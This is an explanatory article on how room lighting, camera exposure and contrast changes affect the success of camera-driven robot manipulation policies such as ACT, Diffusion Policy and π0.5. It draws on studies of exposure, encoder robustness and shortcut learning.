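# How lighting and contrast changes affect learned robot vision policies

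## How camera-driven robot policies work

In robotics, a policy is the rule by which a machine picks its next action. A robot vision policy is a neural network that has learned to turn camera images and joint readings directly into the robot's next movements. Researchers have used such policies to fold laundry, clear tables and put dishes in a sink. The robot gets nearly all its information about the objects in front of it from the images, so a change in lighting, which alters the whole image at once, can change how the robot moves.

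### One control cycle

In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) built a pair of robot arms for less than $20,000 to do tasks such as picking up a small condiment cup and opening its lid. Four webcams, one in front, one above and one on each wrist, record colour images of 480 by 640 pixels. The motors report the positions of the joints and grippers as fourteen numbers for the two arms together.

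The network takes in the four camera images and fourteen numbers from the joints. With three colour values per pixel, the images come to about 3.7 million numbers. Room light affects the image values but not the joint readings.

The network outputs a list of target positions for every joint, covering the next stretch of time in steps of a fiftieth of a second. Small controllers inside the motors drive the joints towards those targets. The network then receives new images, and the cycle repeats. To open the cup, the right gripper tips it over and nudges it into the open left gripper, which closes and lifts it. A finger of the right gripper then pries the lid open from below. An error of a few millimetres is enough to make the attempt fail, and the network relies on the camera to correct such errors. If the nudge pushes the cup slightly too far, the next images show its new position and the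 network adjusts the next targets.

The length of the list affects how often the robot succeeds. Zhao and colleagues tested this in simulation by having the robot carry out each list to the end before taking new images. Average success rose from 1% with one-step lists to 44% with 100-step lists, which cover two seconds of movement. Their finished system instead ran the network at every step and averaged the overlapping predictions, which made the motion smoother.

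Older systems divide this work among separate programs. One finds the cup in the image and estimates its position, another plans a path for the arm, and a controller follows the path. Bad light can cause errors in the first program too, but an engineer can inspect its output, which is either a position or a report that there is no cup. However, the planner needs a model of whatever the arm will touch. Zhao and colleagues judged that modelling the contact during the nudge and the bending of the condiment cup's lid would be much harder than learning the movements directly.

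Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *π0.5* that older methods with built-in grasp prediction or planning have worked in entirely new homes, as long as the task is simple, such as picking up objects. In their own system, the network sends targets to the arms, grippers, torso and wheels 50 times a second, and simple controllers follow them with no separate path planning or collision detection. In a design like this, no later stage checks a movement that a misleading image has produced.

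### Learning from demonstrations

The robot learns its movements from demonstrations instead of following hand-written code. To record a demonstration, a person steers the robot through the task while a computer saves the images, the joint positions and the person's commands. On Zhao and colleagues' rig, the operator moves a smaller pair of arms by hand, and a larger pair copies the motion.

Training then adjusts the network until its output, given the recorded images, comes close to what the operator did next. Black and colleagues write the goal like this:

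$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations and $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ (the images and joint readings). The written instruction, if the policy takes one, is $\ell$, and the operator's next $H$ actions are $a_{t:t+H}$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the network $\pi$ to make the operator's actions as probable as possible, averaged over the demonstrations.

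The policy can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the operator's next movement, because the formula has no term for cups, tables or lamps. The cup's outline is one such pattern, and the shadow the cup cast during recording may be another.

Five policies come up again and again in research on lighting. Two of them usually learn a single task from a small set of demonstrations:

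- ACT, short for Action Chunking with Transformers, is the method of Zhao and colleagues and works as in the cycle above. It is small by current standards, at about 80 million parameters, and learns each task from scratch in about five hours on one graphics card.
- Diffusion Policy comes from Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*. It starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step, guided by the camera images, until a short sequence of actions remains. The robot executes part of the sequence and then takes new images.

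The other three are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a policy built on a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, and it takes a written instruction along with the images.

- OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 970,000 demonstrations from many robots. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), it turns one image and one instruction into seven numbers for the next movement, about six times a second. A later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, which *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduces, outputs continuous values where the original picks from a fixed set of steps.
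- π0 (pronounced "pi oh") joins a 3-billion-parameter image-and-text model to a smaller network that produces the movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, trained it on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations. It takes two or three images, an instruction and the joint angles, and puts out 50 actions at a time.
- π0.5 is its successor. It first produces a short written subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements for it. Its training data include about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes.

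### Success rate and distribution shift

Researchers usually measure a policy by its success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. This figure means little unless the reader knows what counted as a success. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) had a small arm pick a green ball from among red ones, and counted a trial as a success if the ball was in the basket within 30 seconds. Black and colleagues gave π0.5 partial credit, so putting half the dishes in the sink scored around 50%, and their figures are therefore not on the same scale as Cowling's.

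A single success rate also can't show which steps failed. In Zhao and colleagues' hardest task, the robot had to thread one end of a cable tie through a loop at the other end. It picked up the tie in 92% of trials, caught the loose end in 40% and completed the task in 20%.

Trial counts are small because a person has to reset the scene after each trial. Zhao and colleagues ran 25 trials per task on the real robot. Cowling ran ten for each policy at each light level, so one dropped ball changed the success rate by ten percentage points.

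Success rates usually fall when a policy's inputs differ from the recordings it was trained on, a difference researchers call a distribution shift. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) separated this shift into factors they could change one at a time, including lighting, background, table texture and camera position. For each factor $F$, they defined the generalisation gap as $P_T - P_F$, where $P_T$ is the success rate under training conditions and $P_F$ is the rate after the change. On a real robot, new lighting lowered the success rate from 91.7% to 83.3%, a gap of 8.4 points, while turning the camera lowered it to 45.8%.

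That makes lighting seem like a modest problem, and *OpenVLA* likewise lists it among the changes existing policies can handle, while naming unfamiliar objects and clutter as weak points. But the policy Xie and colleagues tested had learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations, far more than many policies have.

### A few dozen recordings in one room

Zhao and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for most of their tasks, each lasting 8 to 14 seconds. With four cameras running at 50 images a second, that comes to between 80,000 and 140,000 images per task. The whole session took only 30 to 60 minutes. In that time the lamps stay where they are and the sun barely moves, so the policy trains on many images taken under nearly the same lighting. Even a team that records over a week will probably work in the same room, under the same ceiling lights and during working hours.

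Collections of web photographs have less of this problem because they come from many places and times of day. Xie and colleagues point out that robotics researchers design and control the surroundings, so their data often lacks the variation that would occur naturally.

VLAs may share this problem, even though they start from models trained on web images of all kinds. People commonly adapt a VLA to their own robot with a small set of new demonstrations, which can be as uniform as any others. Cowling trained ACT and Diffusion Policy on 50 recordings from a single bench, and adapted π0.5 and a compact VLA called SmolVLA with the same 50. Only testing can show how much tolerance to lighting changes remains from the earlier training.

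More varied recordings seem to help in general. When Black and colleagues increased the number of places in π0.5's household data from 3 to 104, performance in unfamiliar rooms generally improved. With 104 places, the policy did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms. Homes differ in furniture, layout and clutter as well as in light, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain is due to lighting.

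In the cable-tie task, both the tie and the table top were black. From the failures they watched, Zhao and colleagues judged that this low contrast was one cause, along with the tie's small size in the image. If they are right, a policy can struggle to locate an object even under the light it was trained in, and lowering the contrast further would make this worse.

### How bright is a room?

Illuminance is the amount of light falling on a surface, measured in lux (lx). The Open University's *Lighting and illuminance* defines one lux as one lumen, the unit for the flow of light from a lamp, falling on one square metre. Light from a simple bulb spreads out as it travels, so a table twice as far away gets a quarter of the illuminance. Illuminance can therefore differ a good deal between two ends of the same kitchen counter.

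Most of the values below come from the Open University. Its indoor figures are recommended levels, so actual rooms may be brighter or dimmer. The evening value comes from *The interindividual variability of sleep timing and circadian phase in humans*, a simulation study that used it as typical of modern home lighting.

| Setting | Illuminance |
|---|---|
| Living room in the evening | about 30 lx |
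| Stairs and corridors | 150 lx |
| Classroom desk | 300 lx |
| Office desk or laboratory bench | 500 lx |
| Electronics assembly | 1,000 lx |
| Hospital operating theatre | 2,000 lx |
| Outdoors under an overcast sky | at least 5,000 lx |
| Direct sunlight | up to 100,000 lx |

Homes are relatively dim for much of the day. General lighting on their floors and other horizontal surfaces rarely exceeds 300 lx, according to *Does architectural lighting contribute to breast cancer?*, a medical paper that reviews light levels in buildings. But a room with several large windows stayed above 1,000 lx from early morning to late afternoon in measurements from *Ambient light level varies with different locations and environmental conditions*.

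Cowling made his 50 recordings at about 500 lx, the recommended level for a laboratory bench. A robot that learned on such a bench and then worked in a living room at 30 lx would have about a seventeenth of the light. A cup in direct sun could get up to 200 times as much light as the bench. The images may change far less than these ratios suggest, because most cameras adjust their exposure automatically.

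Anyone who wants to put such a robot in a home faces four questions. The first is how a change in lighting affects the camera image and, in turn, the robot's movement. The second is how researchers test for this and what they have found. The third is how well laboratory results predict what will happen in a home kitchen, where a mistake could be a nuisance, such as missing a cup, or a danger, such as hitting someone's hand. The fourth is what product safety standards could reasonably require manufacturers to test.

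## Room light, image brightness and contrast are different quantities

A lux meter measures the light in a room, but a robot's policy receives only the camera image, which also depends on the surfaces in the scene, the lens, the sensor and the processing inside the camera. In one experiment, an elevenfold drop in room light changed the average brightness of the main camera's image by only 3%. Conversely, moving a lamp from the ceiling to one side may cast long shadows across the image without changing the lux reading.

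### From lamp to pixel

Take a white cup on a kitchen table, under a ceiling lamp. The lamp's light becomes a pixel value in eight steps:

1. The lamp gives the cup a certain illuminance, say 500 lx. If a second lamp comes on, its light adds to the first.
2. The cup's surface reflects part of this light. A matt white surface may reflect 80% and a black one 5%, so two objects under the same lamp can differ sixteenfold in the light they send to the camera.
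3. The lens collects some of the reflected light. A wider opening, or aperture, lets in more but keeps a narrower range of distances in focus. Less light reaches the corners of the sensor than the centre, and cameras even this out with a correction map that the manufacturer prepares in advance, according to *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021).
4. The sensor collects light for as long as the shutter is open, for example a hundredth of a second. Doubling the shutter time doubles the signal.
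5. Gain multiplies the signal. Photographers know this setting as ISO.
6. White balance multiplies the red, green and blue signals by separate factors, so that the cup also comes out white under a yellowish lamp.
7. Gamma encoding raises the signal to a power of about 1/2.2. This gives dark tones more of the available values because people notice differences in dark areas more than in bright ones, as *Learning Digital Camera Pipeline for Extreme Low-Light Imaging* (2019) explains.
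8. The camera rounds the result to a whole number from 0 to 255 for each colour, which takes eight bits. Anything brighter than the top of the scale also becomes 255, an effect known as clipping.

Real cameras add further steps. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on object detection, also lists tone mapping, which squeezes very bright and very dark areas into the range an image file can hold, and lossy compression. For a rough calculation, though, the eight steps come down to one formula:

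$$V \approx 255\cdot\min\left(1,\; k\,E\,\rho\,t\,g\right)^{1/2.2}$$

Here $V$ is the pixel value, $E$ the illuminance, $\rho$ the fraction of light the surface reflects, $t$ the shutter time and $g$ the gain. The constant $k$ accounts for the aperture and the sensor's sensitivity, and the minimum represents clipping. Below the clipping point, the pixel value is proportional to (light × shutter time × gain) raised to the power 1/2.2.

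Half the light therefore gives 73% of the original pixel value, and a tenth of the light gives 35%. The pixel value depends on the product of light, shutter time and gain, so a camera that gets half the light can restore the original value by doubling either the shutter time or the gain.

The formula is only an estimate. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) gives a power law of the same form, but adds that most modern image processors adjust brightness region by region. As a result, two cameras' images of the same cup can differ in ways that a single exponent can't describe.

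Because of gamma encoding, pixel values in finished images also don't add up the way light does. If each of two lamps alone gives a pixel value of 100, both together give about 137, not 200. In *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a robot arm in a curtained box with eight controllable lamps and had it repeat the same movements under different lighting. Mixing the raw sensor values from two such recordings closely matched a real recording under the combined light, while averages of the finished images deviated from it.

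### Two meanings of contrast

Contrast can describe a whole image or a single object in it. For a whole image, researchers often use the standard deviation of the pixel values:

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(V_i-\bar V\right)^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels and $\bar V$ is their average, the image brightness. For an object, the relevant quantity is the difference from what lies behind it, $C=|V_{\text{object}}-V_{\text{background}}|$.

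An image's overall contrast, $\sigma$, is a poor guide to whether the object the gripper must grasp stands out from its background. In the cable-tie task of Zhao and colleagues, a black tie lay on a black table top. A bright window at the edge of the picture would have raised $\sigma$ without making the tie any easier to find.

Dimming the room lowers both image brightness and contrast. Suppose the cup has a pixel value of 180 and the table 140, a difference of 40. With a tenth of the light and the same camera settings, the values become about 63 and 49, and the difference shrinks to 14. The cup is still about 1.3 times as bright as the table. But rounding errors don't shrink with the signal, and random noise shrinks less than the signal does, so both obscure a larger part of the difference.

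### What automatic exposure can correct

Automatic exposure measures the brightness of recent images and changes the shutter time, the gain or both. The target is usually an average pixel value of about 50% of the scale, according to *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* (2025). Automatic exposure applies one setting to the whole image, so it can reverse a change that affects every pixel by the same factor. Automatic white balance uses a separate factor for each colour, but also applies each one to the whole image.

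| Lighting change | Effect on the image | What the automatic settings can do |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform dimming | Every pixel darkens by the same factor | Exposure restores the brightness, with more noise or motion blur |
| Low contrast | Object and background have nearly the same values | Very little, because more exposure brightens both |
| Shadow | One region darkens, and an edge appears where no object ends | Exposure can brighten the shadow only by brightening everything else |
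| Glare | A lamp's reflection clips a patch to 255 | Less exposure may recover the patch, but darkens the rest |
| Colour cast | Red, green and blue change by different factors | White balance corrects it, unless the light nearly lacks one colour |
| Flicker | Brightness varies between images, or in bands across one | A shutter time that matches the lamp's pulses removes it |

Shadows are hard to correct because they depend on where things are. *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that no pixel-by-pixel adjustment can recover the light a cast shadow has removed. Moving the lamp also shifts highlights and shading, even if average brightness, and therefore camera exposure, stays about the same. In *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a real robot did much worse under side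 light but not under dim light, which fits this distinction between the light's direction and its brightness.

White balance can fail under strongly coloured light. Jin and colleagues had their robot stack red, green and blue cubes, and found that a cube could become nearly invisible when the light matched its colour. White balance scales the red, green and blue signals separately, but scaling up the green signal doesn't help if the lamp emits almost no green. Yellowish household bulbs and bluish daylight are easier to correct because their colour is seldom that strong. But if daylight falls on one end of the table and lamplight on the other, no single set of scaling factors corrects both.

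Many lamps flicker at twice the mains frequency, which is 100 times a second in Europe. A shutter time of exactly a hundredth of a second covers one full cycle of flicker, so every image gets the same amount of light. Cameras have a setting for this, but it has to match the local mains frequency.

### What the correction costs

A camera can compensate for dim light with a longer shutter time, a higher gain or a wider aperture. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) explain that a longer shutter time increases motion blur, a higher gain increases noise, and a wider aperture makes the zone of sharp focus shallower. Many webcams have a fixed aperture, so compensating for dim light adds blur, noise or both.

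A gripper moving at 20 cm per second blurs across 0.7 mm of the scene with a shutter time of 1/300 of a second, and across nearly 7 mm with 1/30 of a second. Zhao and colleagues' robot failed after errors of a few millimetres. On a wrist camera the whole scene blurs, because the camera is moving. At 30 images a second, the shutter can't stay open longer than 1/30 of a second unless the camera delivers fewer images per second.

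Images taken in dim light are noisier because photons arrive at random moments. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$, so with a tenth of the light, the signal is about three times weaker relative to the noise. Gain multiplies signal and noise alike, so it can restore the original brightness, but the image will still be grainier.

Automatic exposure also takes time to react. Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues (2026), in *Bracketing Shows the Way*, drove a small camera car out of a tunnel, from about 30 lx into 80,000 lx, and lowered the camera's frame rate to imitate a vehicle at 32 metres per second. The camera adapted too slowly, and several images were almost entirely white. When they instead cycled through three exposures and used all three to estimate the car's position, the error fell by 78%. The light changed more gradually at the tunnel entrance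 and did not cause this problem.

A household robot moves far more slowly, but switching on a ceiling light could still overexpose a few images in much the same way. Even a camera that adjusted instantly couldn't record both the darkest and brightest parts of some scenes in one exposure. Gamache and colleagues put the range of an 8-bit image at 48 decibels, a ratio of about 250 to 1, while the scene at a tunnel exit can span 120 decibels, or a million to one. A dim kitchen with a sunlit patch on the counter has a milder version of the same problem.

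### Photographs with the camera settings under control

Baek, Park and colleagues tested whether images with a normal average brightness also suit a neural network. They displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off. They varied ISO, shutter time and aperture, and also took photographs on automatic exposure. The collection, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. They then ran image classifiers, which are networks that name the object in a picture, on these photographs.

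ResNet-50, a common classifier, labelled 86.3% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 32.2% on photographs taken with automatic exposure, compared with 80.1% at the best of 27 manual settings. Larger networks lost less accuracy. The best of them, a version of DINOv2 with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 84.3% with automatic exposure and 94.2% at its best setting.

Under automatic exposure, switching the lamps off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points across four classifiers, compared with up to 18.2 points at some manual settings. Automatic exposure compensated for the change in room light, but the smaller classifiers performed poorly on the images it produced.

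Lamps hardly affect how a glowing screen looks, so in a follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) used six lighting arrangements to photograph subjects that emit no light. They also built Lens, a program that takes several photographs of a scene at different settings and keeps the one the classifier labels most confidently. Averaged over twelve classifiers, accuracy was 34.2% with automatic exposure and 59.8% with Lens. Some of the images that worked best looked far too dark or too bright to a person.

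Trying all 27 settings took 2.41 seconds per scene. Restricting Lens to the quickest settings cut this to 0.16 seconds, usually with some loss of accuracy. For a policy that sends new targets 50 times a second, 0.16 seconds is still eight steps, and the arm may have moved in that time.

Software can't simply make up for a poor exposure afterwards, because it can't recover detail that clipping or noise has destroyed at the sensor. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the same two collections with CLIP, a network trained on images and text. When they added random digital changes of hue, saturation and brightness to methods that adapt CLIP to each new image, accuracy on the automatic-exposure photographs mostly fell or stayed about the same. Combining several photographs taken at different camera settings raised accuracy to 67.3% on the harder collection, compared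 with 41.7% for the best method using automatic exposure.

These figures probably overstate the problem for robots. The classifiers had learned mostly from web images, whereas a policy usually learns from the camera it later uses. If that camera ran on automatic exposure during the demonstrations, the policy has already adapted to the images the camera produces. The policy then depends on the camera still producing similar images when the room changes.

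### The SO-101 study

Cowling tested this in November 2026 with the SO-101, a low-cost six-joint arm. A fixed webcam filmed the scene from the front, and a second camera was mounted on the wrist. He ran the four policies on the ball task on two consecutive mornings, ten trials each, with the ball in the same ten starting positions. On the first day, the artificial lights were on and daylight came in freely. On the second, he switched off every lamp and screened the windows.

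Illuminance at the workspace averaged 519 lx on the first day and 45 lx on the second, an 11.5-fold drop. Success hardly changed:

| Policy | Successes at 519 lx | Successes at 45 lx | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −10 (−45 to +29) |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | −10 (−42 to +24) |
| Diffusion Policy | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +10 (−28 to +45) |
| π0.5 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 (−36 to +36) |
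| All four | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 | −2.5 (−23 to +19) |

The images explain why. Cowling decoded every frame and compared the averages with 20 of the training recordings:

| Measure | Training | 519 lx | 45 lx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera, brightness (0–255) | 157.7 | 161.3 | 155.9 |
| Front camera, contrast (standard deviation) | 24.8 | 23.5 | 24.9 |
| Front camera, colour saturation | 0.110 | 0.162 | 0.103 |
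| Wrist camera, brightness (0–255) | 163.3 | 161.6 | 130.4 |
| Wrist camera, contrast (standard deviation) | 40.3 | 34.3 | 31.6 |
| Wrist camera, colour saturation | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.125 |

Brightness fell by 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. The formula shows how much larger the change would have been without compensation. At the position of the front camera, illuminance fell 10.7-fold, slightly less than at the workspace. With exposure locked, and if the light reaching the lens fell by the same factor, average brightness would have dropped to

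$$161.3\times\left(\tfrac{1}{10.7}\right)^{1/2.2}\approx 55$$

out of 255, and contrast from 23.5 to about 8. The camera recorded 155.9 instead, so its shutter time and gain together must have risen about tenfold. The same calculation gives a rise of about sixfold for the wrist camera.

After allowing for the darker picture, Cowling found no loss of sharpness on the wrist camera, and so no evidence of extra motion blur. The frame rate hadn't dropped much either. He couldn't measure noise because video compression had removed most of the grain from the recordings, whereas the policies had worked from the uncompressed images.

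Matching the light level didn't guarantee matching images either. On the first day, the workspace had about the same illuminance as during the training recordings, but the front images were warmer and 47% more saturated. The dim images were closer to the training recordings in colour. A laboratory that logged only lux would have taken the first day as the closer match to the training conditions.

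### How much the trials can show

The comparison for each policy is very weak. If a policy's true success rate fell from 70% to 40%, ten trials at each light level would detect the drop only about 12% of the time. SmolVLA succeeded in only two of ten trials in normal light, so its measured success rate could not have fallen by more than 20 points. Pooling all 80 trials gives somewhat stronger evidence. Cowling estimates only a 2.4% chance that the average success rate fell by 20 points or more, but a 19% chance that it fell by at least 10.

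Cowling repeated the Diffusion Policy trials in low light by mistake, ten minutes after the first set, and left the second set out of the comparison. The policy succeeded seven times out of ten in both sets, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions, and 5.8 matches would be expected by chance. Because individual outcomes varied this much under the same condition, a difference of one or two successes between conditions means little.

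The two light levels were tested on different days, and switching from lamps to screened daylight changed the colour and direction of the light as well as its brightness. The person who placed the balls and scored the trials knew which condition was running. Cowling used one task and one trained version of each policy, and did not test hard shadows, glare or light brighter than in training.

He read the camera settings only after the trials, when both cameras were on automatic exposure and automatic white balance. Together with the steady image brightness, this makes automatic exposure by far the most likely explanation. The largest gap is that he did not test this with a locked-exposure condition.

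The study therefore gives good evidence that images from two cheap cameras showed little of an elevenfold drop in room light, but almost no evidence about how the four policies cope with dark images, because they never received any. It also can't show whether pretraining gives SmolVLA and π0.5 an advantage in poor light.

### The same test with exposure locked

Yang and colleagues tested something close to the missing condition. They trained Diffusion Policy on 40 demonstrations for each of three tasks: putting a cherry in a bowl, sorting a red beanbag from a blue one, and wiping a red mark off a whiteboard. They kept the shutter time (2.6 milliseconds), gain and white balance of both cameras fixed throughout, and made all recordings and ran all trials at night to keep out daylight.

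For the test, two dimmer studio lamps at the sides replaced the overhead lights. The images became 27% darker on the fixed camera and 35% darker on the wrist camera. By the gamma formula, the light fell to about 50% and 39% of its original level, a far smaller drop than Cowling's. Even so, Diffusion Policy went from 26 successes in 30 trials to 7.

The side lamps changed the shadows as well as the brightness, so the effect can't be attributed to dimming alone. Two other results suggest that dimming matters by itself. When Yang and colleagues darkened simulated images directly, without moving any lamp, the average success rate of Diffusion Policy fell from 87% to 44%. Jin and colleagues calibrated their main camera's exposure, then halved the strength of all their lamps at once. Success at stacking the cubes dropped from 70% to 20% (20 trials).

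Diffusion Policy seemed unaffected by an elevenfold drop in room light in Cowling's work, but in these results it often failed when the brightness of its images dropped by much less. The robots, tasks, cameras and training of the policy all differed, so the gap between his result and these doesn't measure the effect of automatic exposure.

Whether to lock the camera's exposure depends on what a test is for. Leaving automatic exposure on tests how the whole robot, camera included, copes with a dim room, while locking it at the training value tests how the policy copes with a dark image, which it will face once the camera reaches its maximum shutter time and gain. In either case, Cowling recommends recording the camera settings and comparing brightness, saturation and white balance with the training recordings before each set of trials. He also advises against changing a setting between training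 and testing, even to correct a mistake. His front camera's flicker filter was set for 60 Hz mains in a country that uses 50 Hz, and fixing it would have changed the images. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) exclude room light by working inside a photographer's light box that costs about $150, so that other laboratories can reproduce both the lighting and the camera view.

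## How a changed image becomes a wrong movement

When the camera can't fully correct for a dim room, or a lamp has been moved and shadows fall on the other side of the cup, the policy has to choose movements based on images unlike those it learned from. The change in the image alters the numbers inside the network, which can send the gripper to the wrong place. From there, the cameras may record even less familiar views.

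### Inside the network

Most networks first rescale the pixel values by subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation:

$$x=\frac{V/255-\mu}{s}$$

Both numbers are computed from a set of training images and stay fixed when the policy is in use. A common choice for the red channel is $\mu=0.485$ and $s=0.229$, from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The white cup's pixel value of 180 and the table's 140 rescale to 0.96 and 0.28, a difference of 0.68. With a tenth of the light and locked exposure, the pixel values fall to 63 and 49, which rescale to −1.04 and −1.28, a difference of 0.24. Rescaling preserves both the darkening and the loss of contrast because it applies the same two numbers to every image.

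The first layer of the network consists of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. An edge filter gives positive weights to the pixels on one side and negative weights to those on the other. The overall darkening therefore cancels out, but the response to the cup's edge is only 35% as strong as before. Many networks then set weak responses to zero, so a faint edge can disappear while a stronger one remains. Later layers, which combine these responses into features such as a rim or a handle, then receive combinations that rarely or never occurred in training.

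Some networks also rescale the responses of their inner layers by each image's average, which partly corrects for uniform darkening. Like automatic exposure, this can't remove a shadow.

### Classifiers and detectors in poor light

Researchers first measured these effects on image classifiers. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and three networks sorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair, as contrast was reduced in steps from 100% to 1%. Although people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, they coped slightly better than the networks with low contrast, and much better with noise and blur. In an earlier version of the work, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), the three networks differed substantially in how well they handled low contrast.

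Simulated low light did much more damage in Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues' *RobustNav* (2021). It cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small classifier, from 69.8% to 35.8%. They also tested a detector, a network that draws a box around each object and labels it. At the most severe level, its mean average precision fell from 62.9 to 6.6 out of 100. Under this measure, a detection counts as correct only if the label is right and the box overlaps the object well enough.

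ResNet-18 is still used in robotics. In Cowling's trials, both ACT and Diffusion Policy used it as their encoder, the part of a policy that turns an image into features. ACT's encoder started from weights learned on ImageNet, while Diffusion Policy's was trained from scratch on the 50 demonstrations.

Larger pretrained encoders tolerate brightness changes much better, at least when the task is to name an object. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, edited ImageNet photographs and averaged the results over a range of severities. CLIP's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.3% with brightness changes and to 67.3% with contrast changes. A large version of DINOv2 lost 0.9 and 0.2 points, respectively. Blur lowered accuracy by 8.3 points for CLIP and 4.4 for DINOv2. This was out-of-focus blur, not the motion blur that a long shutter time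 causes, but the result suggests that using a longer exposure to brighten a dark image could reduce accuracy more than the darkness would have.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the features moved. For each photograph, they computed the smallest ball that contains the features of all its edited versions. A radius of 0 means the edits didn't change the features, and 1 is the maximum. Across different kinds of edit, accuracy fell roughly in line with increases in the radius. They judged the encoders to be generally non-robust, even though the brightness and contrast edits reduced accuracy so little. A classifier can still be correct when the features move, as long as the right label remains the best match. But a policy has to turn the same features into a position, so a small movement in them could matter more.

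*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that changes in brightness and contrast affected CLIP only slightly, but beyond moderate levels they significantly degraded ALIGN, another network trained on images and text. However, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Bao and colleagues that CLIP's features for different pictures grow more alike as image quality gets worse, which makes it harder to tell a cup from a bowl.

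On a real robot, the choice of encoder made a large difference. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, built the same policy on different encoders, using the same demonstrations and training schedule. They tested three of these policies at turning on a lamp, dispensing soap and folding shorts, with 12 trials per task. For one lighting change, they added a bulb that cast shadows across the workspace, and for the other, they dimmed the normal lights.

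| Encoder | What it learned from | Normal light | Extra bulb | Dimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 ViT | Images and text | 36% | 22% | 24% |
| MVP | Filling in hidden parts of images | 52% | 6% | 17% |
| CAIP | Matching first-person video to hand movements | 81% | 51% | 43% |

Only the encoder differed between the policies, so it probably accounts for most of the gap in their success rates. In the soap task, the extra bulb cut the success rate from 94% to 8% for the policy with MVP, and from 100% to 94% for the one with CAIP. Overall, the policy with CAIP, which is Sharma and colleagues' own encoder, also lost a large part of its success. Small changes in a classifier's accuracy therefore don't show that a policy will be safe from lighting changes.

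### Shadows as shortcuts

A policy can also fail because it learned the wrong cue, such as the shadow the cup cast during recording. If the lamp never moved, the shadow's edge predicts the operator's next movement about as well as the cup's outline does, and the edge may stand out more. If a policy learned to close the gripper 5 cm to the left of the shadow's edge, moving the lamp shifts the shadow and the gripper closes in the wrong place.

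Researchers call this shortcut learning. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, describe it with two kinds of factor. Relevant factors $u$, such as the object's position and the instruction, determine the right action. Irrelevant factors $v$, such as the camera's viewpoint or the background, do not. A shortcut becomes possible when the two are not independent in the training data:

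$$p_{\text{train}}(u,v)\neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$$

They worked out how strong the link is when a dataset consists of two equally large parts that have no values of $u$ or $v$ in common:

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

Here $\bar I$ measures how much one factor reveals about the other, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). $C$ is the variety within the two parts, summed over both factors, in bits. If a laboratory records one task by daylight every morning and another by lamplight every evening, neither part has any variety, so $C=0$, $\bar I=1$, and the light alone reveals which task to do. If each part instead had four equally common tasks and four equally common kinds of light, $C$ would be 8 and $\bar I$ would fall to a third. Recording some of the morning tasks in the evening would further weaken the link between light and task.

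Xing and colleagues tested this on a real arm with π0. In their recordings, one camera viewpoint always went with one object and a second viewpoint with another. When they asked for the second object from the first viewpoint, the robot often went for the first object instead. It succeeded in only 20% of these trials. After they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, the shortcut behaviour disappeared and success rose to 75%.

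More variety doesn't help if it stays tied to the task. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but used each viewpoint for only one task. Success on swapped combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero for MiniVLA, a small VLA. By the same logic, recording every task under a different lamp could create a new shortcut. Variety across many complete settings seems to help. In Xie and colleagues' simulated tasks, the largest generalisation gap for any factor shrank from 0.4 to less than 0.1 as the number of training environments rose from 5 to 100.

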